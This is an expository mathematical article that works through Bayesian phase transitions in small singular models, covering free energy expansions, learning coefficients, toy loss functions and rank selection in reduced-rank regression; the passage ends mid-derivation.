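# Worked examples of Bayesian phase transitions in small singular models

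## What a Bayesian phase transition is

A Bayesian phase transition is a sudden shift of a statistical model's posterior distribution from one region of parameter space to another. The posterior is the probability distribution over the model's parameters after updating a prior distribution on n data points. In the models taught in a first statistics course, the posterior narrows around one best parameter as data accumulate and takes the shape of a bell curve. Neural networks, Gaussian mixtures and most other models with hidden structure do not follow this pattern. Nearly all of their posterior may sit around a simple, slightly wrong solution at one sample size, and around a more accurate solution elsewhere in parameter space at a larger one. A change in the true distribution or in the prior can cause the same kind of jump.

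Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the theory of such models, from the late 1990s onward. It explains the jumps as a trade-off between how well a solution fits and how many nearby parameters fit almost as well. Researchers can calculate both exactly, or simulate the posterior well enough to check the answer, only in small models.

### Posterior, loss and free energy

Suppose a true distribution q(x) generates data points X₁, …, Xₙ independently, and a model assigns x the probability p(x|w), where the parameter w is a list of d numbers. The loss L(w) is the expected negative log-likelihood per data point, up to a constant that does not depend on w. Its counterpart on the actual sample, the empirical loss Lₙ(w), is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w). With a prior density φ(w), Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to

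exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) · φ(w).

The integral of this expression over all parameters is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model and prior together assigned to the data in advance. The free energy F is its negative logarithm, so a low free energy means that the model predicted the sample well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits F exactly into two terms. The first is the average of n·Lₙ under the posterior, which measures misfit. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the posterior has narrowed relative to the prior.

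*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if each parameter gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix (the curvature of the loss at the truth) is always positive definite. All other models are singular. The regression y = a·b·x plus Gaussian noise is one of the smallest singular models. The parameters (a, b) = (1, 6) and (2, 3) both give the line with slope 6, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6. These parameters fit any dataset equally well, so if the true slope is 6, the posterior spreads along the curve as far as the prior allows. If the true slope is 0, the best parameters are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two lines crossing at the origin, a shape that no bell curve approximates.

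### The learning coefficient

The number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity for a model like this. Watanabe instead derives a measure from the volume v(ε), the prior probability of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, where K(w) is the amount by which the loss at w exceeds its minimum. In a regular model the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so those parameters fill an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to √ε, and v(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2).

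For the regression with true slope 0, K is a²b² up to a constant factor. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, works through this function on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The area where a²b² ≤ ε is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). At ε = 0.0001 that is about 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b² at the same tolerance.

In general, as ε goes to zero,

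v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. To find them, Watanabe changes coordinates until K becomes a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯ and the prior's volume element becomes a smooth positive factor times |u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂⋯|. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For example, a²b² already has this form, with k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0). Both ratios equal ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1 and m = 1. Around a point on the curve ab = 6, the loss rises quadratically across the curve and stays flat along it, so λ = ½ and m = 1. Solutions of this kind, whose learning coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss rises, are called minimally singular.

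The volume turns into a free energy as follows. The factor exp(−nK) is of order one where K is below about 1/n and negligible where K is much larger, so the marginal likelihood is roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w₀)) times v(1/n), with w₀ a best parameter. Taking the negative logarithm gives

F = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ.

Watanabe proves this expansion with a remainder Rₙ whose distribution converges to a fixed one as n grows. The remainder does not vanish, although *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* writes it as if it did. In a regular model, the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

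The terms after λ log n are not always small. In the crossing-lines example at n = 10,000, λ log n is 4.6, and the multiplicity term subtracts 2.2 from it.

The theorem also requires the parameter space to be compact and the log-likelihood ratio to be an analytic function of w. A network with kinks in its activation function can violate the second condition. Finally, near the best parameters, the mean square of the ratio must be at most a constant multiple of its mean. This last condition holds if the model can reproduce the truth exactly or if the problem is regular. Watanabe warns that it fails in general when neither is the case.

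### Phases and the smallest free energy

A phase is a region of parameter space, usually around one kind of solution, with its own loss and learning coefficient. Some recent work, such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), calls phases "internal models". In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) cover the parameter space with finitely many such regions and require each to have an interior point w* that minimises the loss over that region.

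The minimum must lie in the interior of the region. If the lowest loss in a region lies on its boundary, the loss is still falling there, and the region's posterior mass concentrates near that boundary, which the analyst chose. A direction in which the loss rises linearly from the boundary adds log n to the free energy, whereas an ordinary quadratic minimum adds ½ log n, so the resulting coefficient describes the boundary rather than the model. Saddle points, including the lower-rank solutions of linear networks, also fail this condition. The loss decreases in some directions from a saddle, and the volume of parameters with loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero with ε. Levine points out that the ordinary local coefficient therefore has no meaning there.

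Each phase α has a local free energy F_α, the negative logarithm of the same integral taken over that region alone. The total follows from the local ones. Because the marginal likelihood is an integral, it equals the sum of the integrals over the separate regions, and each of these is exp(−F_α) by definition. Hence F = −log Σ exp(−F_α). A sum of K positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, which gives the bound in Watanabe (2024), *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*:

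min F_α − log K ≤ F ≤ min F_α.

With five phases, the total free energy is within log 5 ≈ 1.6 of the smallest local free energy at any sample size. The posterior probability of phase α is exp(−F_α) divided by the same sum, Σ_β exp(−F_β). If two phases differ in free energy by 3, the posterior favors the lower one by about 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 raises this to about 22,000 to 1, so small differences in free energy determine where nearly all the posterior mass lies.

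### Where two phases cross

Applying the expansion inside each region gives

F_α ≈ n·L(w*_α) + λ_α log n + c_α,

where Chen and colleagues put the log log term, the remainder and the prior's contribution into c_α and treat it as constant. They also replace the empirical loss by the true one. A less visible assumption is the bound on the log-likelihood ratio. A phase with positive loss cannot reproduce the truth, so for a singular phase of this kind the bound needs checking and does not come for free. For minimally singular solutions they note that simpler mathematics is enough.

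Take two phases α and β, and write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the value in β minus the value in α. The two free energies are equal when

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0.

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. If the constants cancel, the condition reduces to

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL.

For n above e ≈ 2.7, the left side is positive and increases with n. If β has the lower loss, ΔL is negative, and a solution exists only if Δλ is positive. The misfit term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only like log n, so the phase with lower loss always has the lower free energy once n is large enough. A transition therefore requires the other phase to have the lower free energy at smaller n, which, with equal constants, is possible only if it has the smaller λ. If one phase has both lower loss and lower λ, it has the lower free energy throughout and no transition occurs. With unequal constants,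 a phase with more prior mass around it can have the lower free energy at small n without a smaller λ. Chen and colleagues find such mixed cases hard to settle in general and plot the free energy curves instead.

In an invented example, phase β has a loss 0.01 lower than the other phase, a learning coefficient 1 higher and a constant 2 higher.

| n | n·ΔL | Δλ·log n | Δc | F_β − F_α | Posterior share of β |
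|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.0 | 5.3 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 500 | −5.0 | 6.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 878 | −8.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 1,200 | −12.0 | 7.1 | 2 | −2.9 | 95% |
| 2,000 | −20.0 | 7.6 | 2 | −10.4 | over 99.99% |

Without the constant, which the leading-order theory omits, the crossing would come at n ≈ 647. Including it moves the crossing by more than a third. The transition is also gradual, with β's share rising from 4% to 95% over about 700 data points. The width of this window relative to the critical sample size shrinks only as Δλ·log n grows.

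The table holds the loss gap fixed, but the gap fluctuates in real samples. If β reproduces the truth and α only comes close, a gap of 0.01 means the log-likelihood ratio has a variance of about 0.02 per data point. Over 878 points, the accumulated gap has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of about 4. Two datasets of the same size can therefore easily leave the posterior in different phases. An experiment has to average over many datasets, and it finds a range of sample sizes for the transition.

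The posterior switches after the point where switching would first improve prediction. Watanabe gives the expected generalisation error, in the ordinary untempered case, as the excess loss of the best parameter plus λ/n, and notes that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error. Applied separately to the two invented phases, this formula gives β the lower error from n = Δλ/|ΔL| = 100 onward. Between 100 and 878 data points, most of the posterior is on the phase that predicts new data worse.

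If the two phases have equal loss, the linear term drops out and the remaining terms in the expansion determine which phase dominates. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls this a Type-B transition, as opposed to the Type-A transitions in the table. Complexity then falls while the lower-order terms rise. If those terms are constant, the crossing is at n = exp(−Δc/Δλ). For example, if λ drops by ½ and the constant rises by 3, the phases cross at n = e⁶ ≈ 403.

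With more than two phases, Chen and colleagues call any swap in rank between two of them a local transition, and a swap at the top of the ranking a global one. They also show that if the constants cancel and the posterior moves from one phase to a second and later to a third, the second move must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the first.

### What can drive a transition, and its order

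Changing the prior or the temperature can also move the posterior, as changing the sample size does. Mixture models often have a Dirichlet prior on the mixing proportions. Watanabe describes a transition as that prior's parameter varies, with different learning coefficients on the two sides and posterior regions that may lie far apart. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, an inverse temperature unrelated to the phase β above. With constants dropped, the crossing condition becomes βn/log n = −Δλ/ΔL, so a higher β acts much like more data.

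*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) varies this power in mixtures, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. Near the transitions, the posterior fluctuates between configurations, and the variance of a summary quantity, multiplied by β, peaks. As β rises, the posterior mass moves to regions where the model uses fewer degrees of freedom. This looks like the reverse of the table above, but it is expected when a model is larger than the truth requires, because the lowest loss is then reached on a degenerate set.

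The true distribution can change too, and this case shows the difference between first-order and second-order transitions most clearly. In a first-order transition, two separate phases swap rank, and both exist before and after. In a second-order transition, phases merge, or one appears or vanishes, as a setting varies. In the regression y = abx, a true slope s above zero gives two separate curves of best parameters, one with a and b both positive and one with both negative. As s falls to zero, the curves meet and become the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The learning coefficient stays at ½, while the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2.

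At finite n, the two curves merge early in the posterior. With unit noise and inputs of unit variance, the loss at the origin exceeds the minimum by s²/2. For s = 0.01 and n = 1,000, multiplying this excess by n gives 0.05, which is far too small to keep the curves separate.

Linear networks can have first- or second-order transitions. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, as a penalty setting γ varies, a network without hidden layers has no transition, one with a single hidden layer has a second-order transition near γ = 0.45, and one with two has a first-order transition near γ = 0.15. But these results concern the minimum of a training loss, which can jump without any posterior being involved.

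### Sorting posterior samples into phases

Formulas for the free energy hold for large n, so simulation is needed to check whether a few hundred data points are enough. The usual tool is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameter as the position of a particle on the surface n·Lₙ(w) − log φ(w). It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the resulting chain sample from the posterior. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version that chooses the length of each path automatically, stopping when the path begins to double back. A classification rule then assigns each draw to a phase, for instance by counting the hidden units that contribute to the output, or by the shape that the weight vectors form. The fraction of draws in a phase estimates its posterior probability, and the log ratio of two phases' fractions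 estimates their difference in free energy. Chen and colleagues use this procedure to study the jump between five-sided and six-sided weight arrangements in a small autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input. They warn that a draw can satisfy the counting rule without lying near the solution the phase is named after, so they group similar draws and inspect samples from each cluster. In any such experiment, if a chain seldom crosses the high-loss region between two phases, the fractions depend on the starting points as much as on the posterior.

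## Loss functions with one or two parameters

With only one or two parameters, the integral of exp(−nK) can be computed exactly and compared with the asymptotic formula. The excess loss functions K(w) below are chosen by hand, and most do not come from a statistical model. Nearly all the calculations use the expected loss instead of the empirical loss, so they have no sampling noise, and any gap between the exact value and the formula comes from the terms the formula drops. Unless stated otherwise, each well (the region around one minimum) has the same constant prior density.

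### A flat well against a sharp well

Suppose a loss function on the line has a sharp well and a flat well. At distance w from a well's minimum, the excess loss is w² in the sharp well and 0.01 + w⁴ in the flat well. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) uses the same rule as Watanabe to compute λ from the exponents of a product of powers. With a constant prior, this rule gives λ = ½ for the sharp well and λ = ¼ for the flat well.

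Both integrals are special cases of

∫ exp(−n·a·w^(2k)) dw = 2Γ(1 + 1/(2k)) · (an)^(−1/(2k)),

where Γ is the gamma function. The sharp well gives 1.772·n^(−1/2) and the flat well 1.813·n^(−1/4), times exp(−0.01n) for its extra loss. Taking negative logarithms and subtracting,

F_flat − F_sharp = 0.01n − ¼ log n − 0.023.

The difference is zero at n ≈ 122, or at n ≈ 120 without the constant. This agreement is partly luck, because 1.772 and 1.813 are nearly equal.

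| n | F_flat − F_sharp | Posterior share of the flat well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.50 | 62% |
| 25 | −0.58 | 64% |
| 122 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 300 | 1.55 | 17% |
| 500 | 3.42 | 3% |

The flat well never holds more than 64% of the posterior, so the transition is weak even though the free energy curves cross where the theory predicts. The flat well's share peaks at n = Δλ/ΔL = 25. According to Watanabe's formula for the generalisation error, this is also where the sharp well begins to predict new data better than the flat well. A sharper transition requires a much smaller loss gap ΔL. With a gap of one millionth, the flat well's share reaches 95% at n = 250,000, and the curves cross at about n = 3.8 million.

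The steepness of the wells also affects the critical sample size. If the wells are 16w² and 0.01 + 4w⁴, the learning coefficients and the loss gap are the same as before, but the constant changes from −0.023 to −1.06 and the crossing moves to n ≈ 244. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) writes everything after the log log term as O(1), which stays bounded as n grows. The expansion is correct, but here the bounded term doubles the critical sample size.

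A boundary can remove the transition. Suppose w in the flat well cannot be negative, as with a variance whose best value is zero. Lin states the monomial rule for non-negative coordinates, so λ is still ¼. The constraint halves the integral, which adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the flat well's free energy. The flat well's share of the posterior then peaks at 47%, so the sharp well has the lower free energy at every sample size.

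### Raising a flat well can make it regular

The online essay *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, part of a series that introduces singular learning theory, uses a one-parameter example to explain the trade between loss and complexity. It starts from

K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴

on the interval from −2 to 2. Near w = −1 this is about 16(w + 1)², and near w = 1 it is about 4(w − 1)⁴, so the coefficients are ½ and ¼. The essay then makes the flat well slightly worse by replacing (w − 1)⁴ with (w − 1 − h)⁴ − k. It chooses h and k so that w = 1 is still a local minimum, now with loss C = 0.1. Numerical integration over an interval of radius 0.5 around each minimum puts the crossing at about n = 17, with the accurate well ahead from then on.

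The essay attributes this crossing to the smaller learning coefficient at w = 1, which it still takes to be ¼. That value cannot produce a crossing, because the equation 0.1n = ¼ log n has no solution. The ratio (log n)/n is at most 1/e, so a difference of ¼ in λ can offset a loss gap of at most 1/(4e) ≈ 0.092.

The modified well is also no longer flat. Solving the essay's two conditions gives h ≈ 0.184 and k ≈ −0.024, and the second derivative of K at w = 1 is then about 1.48. The minimum is an ordinary quadratic one with λ = ½, the same as at w = −1, where the second derivative is about 45.6. The log n terms cancel, and the quadratic approximation to both integrals gives

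0.1n = ½ log(45.6/1.48),

or n ≈ 17.1. So the crossing the essay found is real, but it comes from the ratio of the two curvatures, which the asymptotic formula leaves in its remainder. A footnote in the essay does warn that its formulas are not adequate at low n, on the grounds that they ignore the radius of the intervals.

The same problem usually arises when a degenerate minimum is perturbed to raise its loss slightly. A quartic minimum has no curvature, and most small changes to the function add some. In this family the curvature at w = 1 is roughly 7.6·C^(2/3) for small C, so a very small C leaves a well that behaves like a quartic at moderate n and like a quadratic at large n. The well 0.01 + w⁴ avoids this only because it has no quadratic term.

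### Crossing lines against a single point

With two parameters, the multiplicity m can also matter. Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 + x²y² on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, and x² + y² in a separate region. In the square, the loss is lowest on the cross xy = 0, which is also the set of weights where a tanh unit with one input weight and one output weight outputs zero for every input. The loss on the cross is 0.01 higher than at the minimum of the second region, but that minimum is a single point with a higher learning coefficient.

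The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, like the regression with true slope 0. For a sum of powers, *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) shows by rescaling each coordinate that the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as a power of the tolerance, with no logarithmic factor. The exponents of the coordinates add, so x² + y² has λ = ½ + ½ = 1.

Levine's formula for the area where x²y² ≤ ε, 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε), gives the exact integral for the cross. Multiplying the area by n·exp(−nε) and integrating over ε yields

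√(π/n) · (log n + 1.96),

up to an exponentially small error. The number 1.96 is γ + 2 log 2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The bowl gives π/n. The difference in free energy is therefore

F_cross − F_bowl = 0.01n − ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) + 0.57.

The asymptotic formula keeps the first two terms and replaces the third with −log log n. The table compares the crossings from each version.

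| Calculation | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| λ log n only | 282 |
| λ log n and log log n | 492 |
| Exact integral, x and y from −1 to 1 | 458 |
| Exact integral, x and y from −½ to ½ | 408 |
| Exact integral, x and y from −2 to 2 | 492 |

The log log term shifts the predicted crossing by 210 data points, and most of that shift is real. At n = 282, where λ alone predicts an even split, the cross still has 81% of the posterior. The cross's share peaks at about 94% near n = 66, so this transition is far more pronounced than the one between w² and w⁴.

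The last three rows of the table differ only in the size of the square, with the prior density per unit area held fixed. The arms of the cross reach the edge of the square, so a larger square contains more parameters that fit almost perfectly. If x and y run from −a to a, the 1.96 becomes 1.96 + 4 log a. The bowl is unaffected because its posterior mass lies within about 1/√n of the centre. Widening the prior's range over the cross therefore delays the transition, although λ and m do not depend on a. The match between the two entries of 492 is a coincidence.

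This discrepancy shrinks very slowly as n grows. The gap between log(log n + 1.96) and log log n is 0.36 at n = 100 and 0.13 at n = 1,000,000. At n = 458, it shifts the free energy in favor of the cross by 0.28, while the constant 0.57 shifts it in favor of the bowl, so the two omissions partly cancel. The log log formula would be less accurate in a problem where both errors had the same sign.

### Wells of equal loss

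If the two wells of the one-parameter example have equal loss, the linear term disappears and the posterior odds of the flat well over the sharp one are 1.02·n^(¼). These odds are about 3 to 1 at n = 100 and 10 to 1 at n = 10,000, and reach 100 to 1 only at about n = 91 million. The essay's original polynomial, which has steeper wells, gives about 2.9·n^(¼), or 9 to 1 at n = 100. The essay's numerical integration gives the flat well the lower free energy at every n, as the formula implies.

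In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) proves a general version of this result to study which explanation of the data a Bayesian decision-maker comes to believe. Among parameters that fit equally well, the odds of one with coefficient λ₁ over one with a larger coefficient λ₂ grow as n^(λ₂−λ₁), up to logarithmic factors. The prior changes these odds only by a constant factor, the ratio of its densities at the two parameters.

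The constant can still determine which well has the lower free energy at realistic sample sizes. If the sharp well w² has ten times the prior density of the flat well w⁴, the sharp well has the lower free energy until n ≈ 9,140, when the flat well overtakes it. This is a Type-B transition. With a threefold density ratio, the crossing would be at n ≈ 74. In general, multiplying the ratio by r multiplies the critical sample size by r^(1/Δλ), which is r⁴ here, so a transition with a small Δλ is very sensitive to the prior.

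Jin's running example has two parameters between 0 and 1. A worker explains a poor career by her ability q and her circumstances c. She observes two quantities whose true means are zero, and her model gives them means q(c − d) and q(q − c) for a fixed threshold d. The excess loss is

K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²].

The loss is zero on the line q = 0, where the person has no ability and her circumstances do not matter, and at the point q = c = d, where her circumstances exactly cancel her ability. It rises quadratically in one direction from the line and in two from the point, so the learning coefficients are ½ and 1. Jin concludes that the odds of the no-ability explanation grow as √n, although both explanations fit the data equally well.

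Taking d = ½ and integrating to leading order around each set gives odds of about 0.095·√n in favor of the line, or roughly 10 to 1 at n = 10,000. Setting the odds to one suggests a crossing at n ≈ 110, but this estimate is not very reliable. At that n, the bell curve around the point (½, ½) has a standard deviation of 0.31 in its widest direction, so it overlaps the line half a unit away and the phases are hardly separate.

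Jin then raises the terms c − d and q − c to a power k in the two means. The line keeps λ = ½, and the point has λ = 1/k, because the loss around it now rises with the 2k-th power of the distance. At k = 2 the two coefficients are equal, and for k ≥ 3 the posterior concentrates on the point even though it fixes both parameters. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the rise in loss as well as the number of directions in which the loss rises. At k = 3 the odds of the point grow only as n^(1/6), so increasing them tenfold takes a million times more data.

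A three-parameter case in the same paper also ends in a tie. A person makes two decisions and observes that small changes to either would make no difference. She may conclude that both decisions are exactly right, or that the stakes, a third parameter, are zero. Zero is the edge of the stakes' range, and because she underrates her own ability, the loss rises linearly as the stakes move away from it, which gives λ = 1. The loss rises quadratically in two directions from the set where both decisions are right, which also gives λ = 1. With one decision, the coefficient would be ½ for the decision being right and 1 for zero stakes, which favors the decision being right. With three decisions, the coefficients would be 3/2 and 1, which favors zero stakes.

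Multiplicity can break a tie in λ. Lin ranks pairs (λ, m) by λ first and, where λ is equal, places the larger m lower, because each unit increase in m reduces the free energy by log log n. For example, on the square from −1 to 1, the cross x²y² has λ = ½ and m = 2, while the plain valley x² has λ = ½ and m = 1. The exact odds of the cross over the valley are (log n + 1.96)/2, which is 3.3 at n = 100 and only 7.9 at a million. In Jin's three-parameter case, the volume of near-optimal parameters around the points where both explanations hold is of order ε·log(1/ε), so m = 2 there. The posterior share of parameters outside a fixed neighborhood of those points falls only like 1/log n. Jin's main convergence theorem works at polynomial rates and does not break the tie, but a supplementary result can break some ties.

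Real samples add noise to all these odds. In the coordinates that turn K into a product of powers, Jin's proof writes the empirical excess loss as u^(2k) − u^k·ξ/√n, where ξ is a random term that stays of moderate size. For the flat well w⁴, substituting w = v·n^(−¼) turns the integral into

n^(−¼) · ∫ exp(−v⁴ + ξv²) dv,

so the noise multiplies the evidence by a factor that does not depend on n. If the model is a Gaussian regression that contains the truth, ξ has variance 2. A deviation of one standard deviation upward multiplies the flat well's evidence by 1.93, and one downward multiplies it by 0.69. For the sharp well w², either deviation multiplies it by 1.65. With equal losses, sampling noise therefore blurs the odds by a factor of two or so at any sample size. When the losses differ, the noise in the accumulated gap grows like √n.

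### Merging wells

A second-order transition appears when the two minima of the essay's polynomial slide toward each other. Write

K(w) = (w − t)²(w + t)⁴,

which at t = 1 is the mirror image of the essay's function. For every t above zero, the minimum at w = t has λ = ½ and the one at w = −t has λ = ¼, so the overall coefficient is ¼. At t = 0 the two merge into w⁶, with λ = 1/6. The coefficient jumps at t = 0 and nowhere else.

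At finite n, the exact free energy has no jump. Substituting w = v·n^(−1/6) gives

nK = (v − s)²(v + s)⁴, with s = t·n^(1/6).

The integral is therefore n^(−1/6) times a smooth function of s alone. When s is small, the posterior is close to the one for w⁶, and when s is large, it has two separate peaks. Letting n go to infinity at fixed t gives the coefficient ¼, while 1/6 governs the behavior as t goes to zero at fixed n.

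The height of the barrier between the wells determines how much data it takes to tell them apart. K has a local maximum at w = t/3, where it equals 1.40·t⁶. The posterior density there falls to a twentieth of its value at the minima when n is about 2.1/t⁶, which is 137 data points at t = 0.5, about 33,000 at t = 0.2 and 2.1 million at t = 0.1. Below these sizes, it means little to call the two minima separate phases, even though each has its own well-defined learning coefficient.

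Applying the local formulas anyway produces a transition that does not exist. At t = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the leading-order integral is 1.40 for the sharp well and 0.72 for the flat one, and their sum is more than three times the exact total of 0.62. As n grows, the two local integrals become equal at n ≈ 14,300, but this is not a first-order transition from the sharp well to the flat one, because the barrier times n is only 0.02 there and the posterior has a single broad peak. The false crossing occurs at the same value of s for every t, so no choice of t makes it a real transition. When the density between the wells has dropped twentyfold, the flat well already holds about three and a half times the mass of the sharp one.

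Jin gives a case in which a small error in the model plays the role of t. Jin adds a third measurement to the worker's two with k ≥ 3. The worker's model assigns it the mean −q²(q − c)², and its true mean is τ. The best-fitting parameters do not depend on τ. With k = 3, the point q = c = d has λ = 5/12 when τ = 0, which is below the line's ½. For any τ > 0, the point has λ = 2/3, because the mismatch adds a term τq²(q − c)² to the loss, and this term rises faster near the point than the existing quartic term. In the limit of infinite data, the worker therefore believes the point's explanation when τ = 0 and the line's when τ is positive, however small.

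The exact function can again be used to estimate the sample size at which this reversal occurs. The added term exceeds the quartic one only where (q − c)² is below 2τ/q², and the posterior becomes that narrow only when n is of order 1/τ². For τ = 0.01, the error begins to affect the geometry around the point only after several thousand observations. Even without the error, the odds in favor of the point grow only as n^(1/12), so increasing them tenfold requires a trillion times as much data.

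## Choosing the rank in reduced-rank regression and linear networks

A linear network with one hidden layer is among the few singular models whose learning coefficient is known exactly for every size. Its output is y = BAx + noise, where x has N entries and y has M. The H × N matrix A holds the weights into the H hidden units, and the M × H matrix B holds the weights out of them. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression because the rank of BA, its number of linearly independent columns, is at most H. The true matrix T has rank r ≤ H. With unit noise and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the excess loss is half the sum of the squared entries of BA − T. When M = N = H = 1, the model is y = abx + noise.

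Many pairs (B, A) give the same product, since BG and G⁻¹A define the same function as B and A for any invertible H × H matrix G. If r is smaller than H, the model is overfitted and even more pairs give the same product, because the spare units can cancel in many ways.

### The learning coefficient and its cases

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe derived the coefficient in 2005. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) restates it case by case, and *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) adds the rule for the multiplicity.

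| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| N + H < M + r | ½[HN + r(M − H)] | 1 |
| M + H < N + r | ½[HM + r(N − H)] | 1 |
| N + M < H + r | ½NM | 1 |
| None of these, N + M + H + r even | ⅛[2(H + r)(N + M) − (N − M)² − (H + r)²] | 1 |
| None of these, N + M + H + r odd | ⅛[2(H + r)(N + M) − (N − M)² − (H + r)² + 1] | 2 |

The third row corrects a misprint in Hayashi and Sawada, whose version contains an undefined symbol. The value ½NM follows from an equivalent formula in Ferry and colleagues, which also makes the table easier to understand:

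λ = ½ · min over s of { r(M + N − r) + s(M − r) + (N − r − s)(H − r − s) },

where s runs from 0 to min(N, H) − r. The expression in braces counts the independent conditions that the weights must meet to reproduce T. The term r(M + N − r) is the number of conditions that fix the part of BA that T uses. The other two terms make the spare units contribute nothing. If the spare units' input weights have rank s, holding them to that rank takes (N − r − s)(H − r − s) conditions, and making the output weights cancel what remains takes s(M − r) more. Each s is a different way to be silent, and the way with the fewest conditions has the most volume around it. Most solutions in that family are minimally singular.

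In the odd case, two neighboring values of s tie for the minimum. Two families of solutions with equally many conditions then meet, which makes the multiplicity 2. The smallest example is the regression y = abx with true slope 0, where the unit outputs 0 on each of the crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, obtains the known value of λ for one reduced-rank case by a different method, which uses points where the set of true parameters is smooth and in general gives an upper bound on λ.

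*A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) tabulates the coefficient for 5 responses and 3 covariates. The last column below is added for comparison.

| Model rank H | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 | Half the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | | 8 |
| 3 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 | 12 |

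The multiplicity is 1 except for a rank-3 model with a true rank of 0, where it is 2. In each row, the last entry before the weight count is for a true rank equal to the model rank, and it is half the dimension of the set of matrices the model can represent. Standard practice uses this number in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) whatever the true rank. For a rank-3 model and a true rank of 0, the BIC penalty is 7.5 log n, but the correct penalty is 4.5 log n. Drton and Plummer use this excess penalty to explain why BIC tends to choose too small a rank in simulations.

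### Separate models of rank 0 to 3

This invented example has N = M = 5 and a true matrix with singular values 1, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the strengths of its three independent components. The crossings below are calculated from the asymptotic formula, not taken from a published experiment.

The best rank-k matrix keeps the k largest components, so its excess loss is half the sum of the squares of the components it drops. Suppose an analyst fits four separate models, of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3, and compares their free energies.

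| Rank of the model | Excess loss | λ | Overtakes the previous rank at n ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 8 | 480 |
| 3 | 0 | 10.5 | 4,170 |

For the last crossing, the loss gap is 0.005 and the coefficients differ by 2.5, so n / log n = 500. Each crossing is a first-order transition in the choice of model, since both models exist before and after it. The components enter from strongest to weakest. A component a third as strong requires about nine times as much data, before adjusting for the logarithm and the change in Δλ.

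Sampling noise makes these values vary between datasets, as in the earlier two-phase example. At n = 4,170, the rank-3 matrix has an expected log-likelihood advantage of 20.9, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A change of one standard deviation moves the crossing by about 1,500 data points.

### One network with three hidden units

A single network with H = 3 can represent every rank up to 3, so an analyst can fit it alone and ask which rank the posterior favors. If T had exactly rank k, the formula would give this network the coefficients in the next table. Using them as local coefficients for the rank-k solutions gives a new set of crossings.

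| Rank of BA | λ | m | Crossing from λ log n alone | Crossing with log log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 2 | | |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 171 | 126 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1 | 1,457 | 1,916 |

The lower ranks have higher coefficients here than as separate models because the spare units still have to contribute nothing to the output. The coefficients differ less from one rank to the next, so the crossings come earlier. The log log term moves one crossing down by a quarter and another up by almost a third, because the multiplicity alternates between 2 and 1.

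There is a more serious objection to this table. Inside the larger network, the lower-rank solutions are saddles, where the local coefficient has no meaning, as Levine pointed out. Take the best rank-2 matrix and let a and b be the input and output weights of the third unit, both zero at first. If a₁ and b₁ are their components along the missing singular directions, the excess loss is

0.005 − 0.1·a₁b₁ + ½|a|²|b|².

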